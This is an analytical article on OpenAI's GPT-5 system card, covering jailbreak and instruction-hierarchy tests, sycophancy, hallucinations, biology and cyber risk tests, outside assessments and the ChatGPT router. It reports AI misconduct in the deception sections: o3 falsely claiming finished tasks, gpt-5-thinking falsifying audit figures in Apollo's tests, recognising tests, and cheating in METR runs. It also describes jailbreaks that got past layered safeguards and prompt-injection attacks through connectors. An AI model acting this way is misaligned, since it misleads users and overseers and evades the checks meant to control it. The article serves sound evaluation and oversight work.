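| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

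OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as generally on par with o3 and gpt-5-main as close to parity with GPT-4o. This is fair, though it may understate the results for gpt-5-thinking, which scored higher than o3 in all four rows. gpt-5-main scored slightly lower than GPT-4o in three of the four. The differences are at most 0.7 points, and OpenAI gives no margins of error.

The difference between the two GPT-5 models is much larger. In jailbreak tests on non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5% of the time, a ratio of about thirteen to one. The ratio between GPT-4o and o3 was about four to one. OpenAI's reasoning models were already harder to jailbreak than its chat models, and the gap widened with GPT-5 because only the reasoning model improved. In ChatGPT, how often a known jailbreak works may therefore depend on which model the router chooses.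 The test covers only the models, not the product's other protections.

### Conflicting instructions

OpenAI sorts the instructions a model receives in a finished product into system, developer and user messages, and trains its models to prioritize them in that order. It calls this the instruction hierarchy. Without it, a user could override a developer's rules by asking, and a developer could override OpenAI's in the same way.

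OpenAI tested the hierarchy in two ways. In one test, the system message contains a secret, and a malicious user tries to make the model reveal it. In the other, the user tries to make the model output the words "access granted", which the system message forbids unless the user meets a secret condition.

gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on these tests. OpenAI acknowledges the regressions and promises a fix, but does not suggest a cause. The weakness matters most to developers who built products on gpt-5-chat-latest, the API name that appears to correspond to gpt-5-main, because they rely on such instructions to keep users within limits.

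OpenAI's announcement on the same day said that "GPT-5" was significantly better at following instructions, including the custom instructions that users can set in ChatGPT. It did not mention that the model answering most ChatGPT messages had become worse at resisting attempts to override instructions. Both claims can be true, since following an instruction and resisting such attempts are different skills. By September 2026, the weakness in resisting such attempts had largely disappeared from OpenAI's own tests, on which OpenAI reports a score of 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra.

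### Sycophancy

After withdrawing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. It is easy to edit, but OpenAI says editing it has less effect than further training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

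OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery or excessive agreement. The online test measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of real responses from early trials comparing gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o.

| Measure of sycophancy (lower is better) | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
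| Online, free users | Baseline | 69% lower | No result |
| Online, paying users | Baseline | 75% lower | No result |

In one sentence of the card, OpenAI swaps the scores of GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. The card's table and its statement that gpt-5-main did nearly three times better show that 0.052 is gpt-5-main's score.

OpenAI gives no sycophancy score for o3, so this is the only case where gpt-5-thinking cannot be compared with its predecessor. With a score of 0.040, gpt-5-thinking was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, a chat model, but it is unknown whether it was also less sycophantic than o3.

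The evidence for gpt-5-main is stronger. The online result is more persuasive than the offline one, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar offline test. Online, sycophancy in ordinary conversations fell by at least as much as the 64% measured offline. But OpenAI calls the online result preliminary and gives only the relative change, so readers cannot tell from the card how common sycophantic replies were before or after.

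In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies "from 14.5% to less than 6%". The 14.5% is GPT-4o's offline score, while "less than 6%" would fit either GPT-5 model.

### Factual errors

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI measured hallucinations in conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, with web search switched on. A grading model, which could also search the web, checked each response for factual errors.

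The share of factual claims with an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3. Because the baselines differ, these percentages do not show how the two GPT-5 models compare with each other.

These reductions are also smaller than the 44% and 78% drops in responses with at least one major error. The launch announcement appears to use this response-level measure, which leaves out minor errors and counts a response only once, however many mistakes it contains. Reading the announcement to mean that the fast model makes 45% fewer mistakes would overstate the improvement, because its share of false claims fell by only 26%.

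All of these figures depend on the grader. When OpenAI had people check claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the human checkers had missed. That is reassuring, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, and disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the aim is to count errors. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with every model, the ranking should hold, but the exact percentages are less certain.

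OpenAI used a different procedure for LongFact and FActScore, the public sets of open-ended questions. o3 listed the factual claims in each response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. Even when both models could search the web, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. o3 was also grading its own answers, but any bias would presumably favour o3, so it is unlikely to explain gpt-5-thinking's lead.

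SimpleQA tests what a model knows without web search. A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. In OpenAI's card, the table lists accuracy and the hallucination rate, both as shares of all questions. The share that the model declined follows from these:

abstention = 1 − accuracy − hallucination rate

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, this is 1 − 0.22 − 0.26 = 0.52, and for o4-mini it is 1 − 0.24 − 0.75 = 0.01. The last two columns below come from the same kind of calculation.

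| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention | Share wrong when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 54% |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 74% |

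gpt-5-thinking-mini knew slightly less than o4-mini but gave about a third as many wrong answers, because it declined more than half of the questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this pair to argue against ranking models by accuracy alone. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and an admission of ignorance has none, so a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks like the better model.

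Reasoning models do not always guess this much. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two earlier ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. gpt-5-thinking-nano had a lower rate than gpt-5-thinking, at 0.31 against 0.40, but only because it rarely answered, and about three quarters of its answers were wrong. Most of gpt-5-thinking's six-point improvement over o3 also came from declining more questions, since its accuracy rose by only one point.

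The gains for gpt-5-main were also small. Its accuracy was two points higher than GPT-4o's, and its rate of wrong answers was five points lower. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* from that October reports the same accuracy for the mid-August version of ChatGPT's default model but a hallucination rate of 0.49 instead of 0.47, so differences of a few points call for caution.

### Deception

OpenAI uses "deception" for cases in which a model's answer misrepresents its reasoning or what it has done. For example, o3 sometimes told users that it had finished tasks when it hadn't. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for falsely claiming to have finished a task if the grader can't distinguish a convincing claim from finished work.

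To counter this, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, the tools it needed were broken, or the request lacked something essential, like an image the user had forgotten to attach.

The tests compare gpt-5-thinking only with o3:

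| Test | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | Deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Web browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Questions about missing images | Deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions recognised (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.44 |

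For the third test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers most of the time. AbstentionBench, which comes from outside OpenAI, contains questions that no one could answer properly because they are incomplete or rest on a false premise.

gpt-5-thinking improved most on the first three tests, which closely resemble the situations in which OpenAI trained it to be honest. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, where it still failed to abstain in nearly half of the cases in which it should have. This suggests that the training carried over only partly to less familiar problems.

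OpenAI also checked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, using a monitor, a program that reads a model's chain of thought. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. In an internal trial, about 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive responses. It may be less precise in everyday traffic, because false alarms tend to make up a larger share of flags when deception is rare. The drop from o3 is still good evidence of progress, since OpenAI applied the same monitor to both models.

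gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, in which the model decided not to cite sources although its system prompt required it to. In many of these cases, according to OpenAI, there was no relevant source to cite.

There are no comparable results for gpt-5-main, which has no chain of thought to monitor. When a fast model falsely claims to have checked something, there is no earlier text to show whether it misrepresented what it had done or made a mistake.

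This explains why OpenAI could not use the monitor on gpt-5-main, but it is less convincing for the other tests. If a model confidently describes a missing image, its answer shows this, so OpenAI could presumably have run that test on gpt-5-main and GPT-4o.

### Health

On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI reported scores of 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking, 31.6% for o3 and 25.5% for gpt-5-main, the fast model. Someone who switched from o3 to the routed GPT-5 for medical questions could therefore have got a lower-scoring model if the router sent their question to gpt-5-main.

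GPT-4o's score of 0.0% on the same test doesn't mean that every answer was worthless, because penalties can cancel out points earned. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that leading models found especially difficult. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with up to 10 points for something a good answer should contain and a penalty of up to 10 points for something it should not. The score for a conversation is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the maximum number of positive points.

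In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant. One example involved a haemophilia patient with a bleed that would not stop. A response could earn 10 points for immediately telling the user to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses of the clotting treatment, and would lose 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no doses and did not tell the user to get help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −12%.

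*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages the scores of all conversations, including negative scores, and raises a negative average to zero. GPT-4o's 0.0% therefore means that its penalties roughly equalled or exceeded the points it earned. If its true average was negative, gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o by more than the 25.5 points that the published scores suggest.

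OpenAI also measured three kinds of error, using examples that at least two physicians had validated. gpt-5-thinking hallucinated about an eighth as often as o3 in difficult health conversations. It made errors in potentially urgent situations less than an eighth as often as o3 and less than a fiftieth as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI no longer detected any cases where gpt-5-thinking failed to adapt its advice to the user's part of the world, where diseases and access to care may differ.

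On these three measures, gpt-5-main did better than every earlier OpenAI model in the comparison, including o3, even though o3 scored higher overall on HealthBench Hard. The overall score also rewards completeness and clear communication, so gpt-5-main may have given less thorough answers than o3 while making fewer of the errors physicians considered most important to avoid.

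## Severe-risk tests and the models they covered

OpenAI's severe-risk tests measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause great harm and had got past its refusals, while its everyday tests mostly measure how models respond to requests they might get in normal use. OpenAI ran most of the severe-risk tests on gpt-5-thinking. It also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Where relevant, it used a helpful-only version of the model.

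### High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence

OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, as it had done with ChatGPT agent in July. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but judged the model to be "on the cusp" of this ability. OpenAI made the decision mainly to prepare for future updates to gpt-5-thinking, which might be more capable.

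The test results don't show a large improvement over o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. All five tests were about biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological threats because they could be more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results to judge both kinds of threat.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain steps in the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only gpt-5-thinking seemed able to combine information on all five stages |
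| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions, some with images) | Work out why a laboratory experiment failed | 22.1% (median expert) | Every model scored higher |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Fix serious errors planted in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Every model scored lower; ChatGPT agent did best |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that depend on hands-on experience | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Every model beat 63% and none beat 80%; o3 did best |
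| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Fix errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | gpt-5-thinking did best, one point above o3 |

Every model beat an expert baseline on two of these tests. But none of the five tests measures how much further a novice would get with the model's help, which is what the threshold concerns. A model may answer troubleshooting questions well and still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. OpenAI also asked experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this exercise but gives no ratings.

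SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, independently found that gpt-5-thinking was about as capable as o3. On its Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions matched to their specialities. On a test about human pathogens, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% and o3 scored 58.3%. SecureBio also set longer tasks, but the ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused them all, so only the helpful-only version produced scores. On a task about automating laboratory work with a robot, that version scored 0.15, while o3's helpful-only version and the human baseline both scored 0.22.

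Helpful-only models don't always score higher than ordinary ones. On the pathogen test, helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost 11 points below the ordinary model. Refusals were rare or absent on these question sets, so safety training would have done little to lower the ordinary model's score. The two versions also date from different days in July, and SecureBio's results can't show what caused the gap.

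OpenAI also ran the biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, because a modest gain from extra computation could move a model from just below a threshold to above it. OpenAI doesn't single out pro's result on any of the five tests in its written commentary.

### Which models the biological safeguards cover

The safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model have three main layers in GPT-5. First, OpenAI trained the models to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics. Second, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the response is safe to show. Third, OpenAI looks for users who seem to be seeking help with a biological threat, and can ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police.

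OpenAI says that its system-level protections cover all production traffic for gpt-5-thinking, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, and for gpt-5-thinking-mini. This stated coverage is wider than the formal High designation, which doesn't include gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI doesn't name gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano when it describes the coverage, and gives no reason. According to the card, the protections apply when the router sends a ChatGPT message to gpt-5-thinking, but it is unclear whether they apply when gpt-5-main answers.

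GPT-5 was also the first release in which OpenAI offered a High model through its API, where OpenAI often can't tell one end user from another. OpenAI therefore introduced an optional identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off a whole product. Developers who decline to use the identifier after repeated harmful requests may lose access.

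OpenAI tested the first layer, the models' own training, on two sets of difficult biology prompts:

| Test set (not_unsafe) | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts by experienced red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

Both GPT-5 models improved on o3. On the harder set, gpt-5-thinking still gave unsafe answers about 8% of the time, and the automated checks would have to catch those.

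OpenAI did not retest those checks for GPT-5 because it reused the models that had performed them for ChatGPT agent. The figures in the GPT-5 card come from that earlier launch. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have flagged, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted the false alarms so that the monitor would miss less of that content.

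### The cyber range, where the smaller model did better

One of OpenAI's two kinds of cybersecurity test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into software or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran more than 100 of these challenges, and neither gpt-5-thinking nor gpt-5-thinking-mini improved on earlier models. ChatGPT agent remained the best at university-level challenges and o3 at professional ones.

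The cyber range is closer to a real attack. The model must plan an operation in a simulated network, find weaknesses, and combine them to reach a goal. OpenAI enlarged the range from two scenarios to five for the GPT-5 card and gave each model 30 attempts per scenario. In the main condition, the model receives only the goal and a login key, and in a second, it also gets a rough plan.

| Scenario | Difficulty | gpt-5-thinking, unaided | gpt-5-thinking-mini, unaided | gpt-5-thinking, with hints | gpt-5-thinking-mini, with hints |
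|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining higher access rights in a small network | Light | Never solved | Solved twice | Solved infrequently | Solved consistently |
| Obtaining cloud credentials from a badly coded web server | Light | Never solved | Never solved | Solved infrequently | Solved a few times |
| Setting up remote control of an isolated machine | Light | Never solved | Never solved | No success reported | Solved a few times |
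| Tampering with shared content through a chain of weaknesses | Light | Never solved | Never solved | No success reported | No success reported |
| Breaking into an online retailer | Medium | Never solved | Never solved | No success reported | Solved, the first model to do so |

OpenAI's main measure is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The usual way to estimate it from a larger number of attempts is:

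pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For gpt-5-thinking-mini in the first scenario, n is 30, c is 2 and k is 12:

pass@12 = 1 − C(28, 12) / C(30, 12) = 1 − (18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 0.65

The mini solved the scenario in 2 of 30 attempts, a success rate of under 7%, which gives a pass@12 of about 65%. ChatGPT agent solved it once in 30 attempts, which gives a pass@12 of 40%. A reader who mistook these scores for single-attempt success rates would greatly overestimate both models.

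The mini's two successes are also weak evidence that it is better at hacking than gpt-5-thinking. If the two models were equally capable and had two successes between them in 60 attempts, the mini would get both about a quarter of the time by chance. The results with hints are stronger evidence, because the mini solved four scenarios and gpt-5-thinking solved two.

OpenAI says the likely explanation is that gpt-5-thinking's runs are typically shorter than the mini's. If so, gpt-5-thinking's score of zero partly reflects how long it worked, and it might have done better if OpenAI had made it continue. OpenAI lists longer runs among the things that could bring out more ability.

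OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series does not reach its High capability threshold in cybersecurity. The one scenario that the mini model solved unaided required little depth across different skills, and the model needed considerable help with the others. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable given the cyber range results, since no model came close to carrying out attacks reliably by itself.

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, gave gpt-5-thinking up to 50 turns to find a secret in each of 36 challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones, and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 could not, although the two models were level in OpenAI's own tests. In one of these challenges, gpt-5-thinking found a signing key on an unprotected file server, used it to impersonate another machine, and obtained the secret from the target.

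Pattern Labs still concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own account, Irregular described cases in which GPT-5 identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, or pursued simpler ideas that failed. The company called GPT-5 smarter than earlier models but not a dependable offensive tool.

Palisade Research later entered GPT-5 in live hacking competitions. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report that it finished 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest. They used ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they were testing products. Their case studies name GPT-5 Pro, for which OpenAI had reported no cybersecurity results. The competition consisted of separate puzzles, and people chose which ones to pass to the system. A high rank is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding about complete attacks, and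 Reworr and colleagues agree that AI could not yet run full operations without human guidance. The rank does suggest, however, that the card's capture-the-flag results understated what a determined user could get from GPT-5.

### AI self-improvement and the two SWE-bench scores

OpenAI also placed gpt-5-thinking below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI reports modest improvement on all six tests in this category, although ChatGPT agent kept the highest score on two. One test uses 20 real problems from OpenAI's research and engineering, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. gpt-5-thinking had the highest score of any model at 2%, which means it solved less than one problem per run on average.

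Another of the six is SWE-benchVerified, on which gpt-5-thinking has two scores. OpenAI reported 74.9% in the launch announcement and plotted a second score, from the card's run at maximum verbosity, in a chart. Both runs tested the same model on 477 problems but at different settings, so neither score is a correction of the other.

Maximum verbosity makes sense for testing how much a model can do. But the API did not offer it, so developers who repeated any of the severe-risk tests could not match OpenAI's conditions exactly.

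### Outside assessments before release

OpenAI also gave several organisations early access to GPT-5 under non-disclosure agreements. Some received helpful-only models or access to the chain of thought, which outsiders normally can't see. The assessors chose their own methods, but OpenAI reviews and approves what such assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the result.

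The table shows the findings as OpenAI summarised them in the card.

| Assessor | Version tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | gpt-5-thinking and its helpful-only version | About as capable as o3 in biology |
| Pattern Labs | gpt-5-thinking | Better than o3 at hacking, but solved no hard challenges |
| METR | gpt-5-thinking | 50% time horizon of 2h15m, against 1h30m for o3 |
| Apollo Research | gpt-5-thinking and its helpful-only version | Deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, against 8% for o3 |
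| Microsoft AI Red Team | Several checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking | As safe as o3 or safer in most critical harm categories |
| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking in the API, with safeguards | No jailbreak that passed every layer and kept high-quality output |
| Gray Swan | gpt-5-thinking, tested by red-teamers on Gray Swan's platform | 277 successful jailbreak reports in 28,367 attempts |
| CAISI (US government) | gpt-5-thinking | No findings reported |
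| UK AI Security Institute | gpt-5-thinking and prototype safeguards | Several jailbreaks, one of which evaded every layer |

None of these entries is about gpt-5-main, the model that answers most ChatGPT messages. The outside evidence therefore supports claims about the reasoning model but contains little information about gpt-5-main.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks assessing whether gpt-5-thinking could be dangerous when it acts on its own. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes an expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do them. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance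 of success to the human time.

gpt-5-thinking's 2h15m therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person. Nor does it have an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of work.

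The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, which includes o3's 1 hour 30 minutes. GPT-5's lead over o3 is more certain than this overlap suggests because, as METR explained in its report on a later model, much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models similarly. In that report, METR also put GPT-5's 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, at only 26 minutes.

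METR (2026) later repeated the measurements with a larger set of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for o3 from 94 to 121. GPT-5 had not changed, so horizons from different versions of the test should not be compared. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements.

METR tentatively concluded from its tests that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to survive and copy itself outside human control. METR thought this would remain true after another improvement about as large as the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

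These conclusions depend partly on information from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model in ways that directly encouraged it to hide its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says such assurances increased the organisation's confidence in the results. The arrangement gave METR more information than it had in earlier assessments, but an outsider can't check the assurances.

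METR also pointed out a problem with testing a model just before its public release. The risks it studied could arise before then, while OpenAI uses the model internally or if someone steals it. If METR had found a serious danger at that stage, the best time to act would already have passed.

### Deception and awareness of being tested

An assessment is misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. METR used an automated monitor to review the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence that gpt-5-thinking deliberately underperformed. But the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it identified METR's exact task. The monitoring also revealed many cases of cheating.

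Apollo Research tested for deception in more than 4,600 runs, using situations designed to tempt the model into covert or deceptive actions. gpt-5-thinking took such actions about half as often as o3, while its helpful-only version did so in 28% of runs. These rates apply to the test situations and are not estimates for everyday use.

After the launch, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception in one of its tests and published new averages. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives average rates of 2.46% for GPT-5, 5.12% for o3 and 28.36% for the helpful-only version. The ratio between GPT-5 and o3 stayed about the same.

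GPT-5 did worse than o3 on at least one test, although it did better on average. In this test, the model takes measurements for an organisation and reports them to an auditor, knowing that honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported false values in 3% of runs when its goal was worded mildly, and in 21% when the instructions stressed that the goal was the only thing that mattered. o3 falsified almost nothing in either case. The honesty of gpt-5-thinking can therefore depend heavily on how a developer words its instructions.

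Apollo Research also no longer considers its test-awareness result clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test. In the system card, Apollo reported that the model showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. With improved graders, it found that differences between the test environments explained this pattern, and that there was no consistent link within single environments.

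GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs, and in 14% it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. Apollo therefore can't rule out that the model behaves less well in real use. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's own deception tests, but less to its monitoring of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Testing the model and testing the product

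Microsoft's red team tested gpt-5-thinking with more than 70 experts and nearly a million automated conversations. It rated the model qualitatively safer than o3 on content such as violence and on dangers such as malware. It also found that the model could respond better in some situations where a user seems to be in mental distress. Microsoft said in its launch announcement that it had tested the reasoning model, but on its Azure blog it attributed the result just to "GPT-5". Microsoft had a commercial interest in a good result because it was building GPT-5 into its own products on launch day.

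The security company SPLX reached a very different verdict, finding GPT-5 "nearly unusable for enterprises" without additional instructions, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). CyberScoop doesn't specify which of the card's models SPLX tested, so the two verdicts may concern different models.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the most demanding test of the biological safeguards. It had access to prototype safeguards, OpenAI's internal policies and the monitors' chains of thought. The institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable, and OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out.

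An ordinary attacker would have had a harder time than the institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company had switched off account bans for the institute, and towards the end of the work, developing such an attack triggered many warnings. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than in May. The finding still shows why OpenAI claims only to have sufficiently minimised the risk and acknowledges that people may discover new jailbreaks after release.

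Other red-teamers had less success. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours on the API and found one potential way past the monitoring, but it badly degraded the model's answers. OpenAI also hired 19 biologists, who spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information useful for weapons development, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. About 1% of the Gray Swan attempts succeeded, and OpenAI made a similar judgement about the 60 examples it reviewed.

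CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested gpt-5-thinking's capabilities and safeguards, but OpenAI published no findings from that work. CAISI's best-known result from this period concerns a different product, ChatGPT agent, so it is not evidence about GPT-5. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two vulnerabilities in the agent that could have let an attacker control its computer session and impersonate the user on websites. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

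One assessment in the GPT-5 card covers the ChatGPT product. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to attack ChatGPT through its connectors, which give it access to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards before release. These results depend on how OpenAI built the connectors as well as on the model. Gray Swan ran a prompt-injection benchmark on models alone, and gpt-5-thinking resisted the attacks better than the other models tested.

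OpenAI also had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing compare gpt-5-thinking with o3. They asked both models for help planning violent attacks, without knowing which was which, and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time. The result was less certain in a similar comparison on biological weapons, where judges rated gpt-5-thinking safer 60.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.2% to 66.9%).

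It is unclear how many hours this work took. In the week of the launch, CyberScoop quoted the card as reporting that more than 400 outside testers had spent over 9,000 hours on it. The card now gives the same number of testers but more than 5,000 hours, and does not explain the change.

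## The router: what was documented and what happened at launch

OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models separately, but in ChatGPT the router chose between them by default. The quality and safety of an answer therefore depended partly on whether the router picked the right model. OpenAI describes the router only in the card's introduction, in a few sentences that it repeated almost word for word in the launch announcement.

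### What OpenAI disclosed about the router

OpenAI says the router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent. It gives an example only of explicit intent, a user who writes "think hard about this". It doesn't explain which types of conversation the router distinguishes or how it judges complexity.

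The card and the announcement differ slightly on how much weight an explicit request for reasoning carries. The card lists it as one of the router's four inputs. OpenAI told paying users in the announcement that they could type such a request "to ensure reasoning is used", which implies that it overrides the other inputs.

OpenAI continuously trains the router on data from real use, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and "measured correctness". OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures correctness. Switches help identify the router's mistakes, because someone who gets a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model probably needed that model from the start. At launch, only paying users had a menu for switching, so OpenAI probably learned less from switches about the router's mistakes with free users.

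None of these signals directly measures safety. An answer can be popular and correct and still break OpenAI's rules, for example if it gives accurate instructions for a crime. OpenAI's list is not exhaustive, so the company may also have trained the router on safety data without saying so.

The card does not give the usage limits at which the mini models take over. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) lists those that applied at launch:

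| Plan | GPT-5 with automatic routing | GPT-5 Thinking, selected by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 messages every 5 hours, then GPT-5 mini | 1 message a day |
| Plus | 80 messages every 3 hours, then GPT-5 mini | 200 messages a week, then unavailable |
| Pro and Team | Unlimited, subject to rules against abuse | Unlimited, subject to rules against abuse |

This fallback depends on how many messages a user has sent, regardless of how difficult the next one is. For example, a free user's eleventh message in five hours went to a mini model. Messages that the router automatically switched to GPT-5 Thinking did not count towards the weekly limit.

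At launch, the fallback did not apply to Plus users who manually selected GPT-5 Thinking. Once they used their 200 messages, they could not select that model again until the limit reset. Five days after launch, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 Thinking mini as their fallback.

OpenAI planned to combine the models into one "in the near future". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that this single model would also replace the router. But a later OpenAI help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, still describes automatic switches from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking.

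### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI gives no error rate for the router, so readers can't tell how often it sent hard messages to the fast model or easy ones to the reasoning model. OpenAI says the fast model answers "most questions" but doesn't report what share of messages each model answered. The card also has no test in which the router chose the model and OpenAI then graded the answer.

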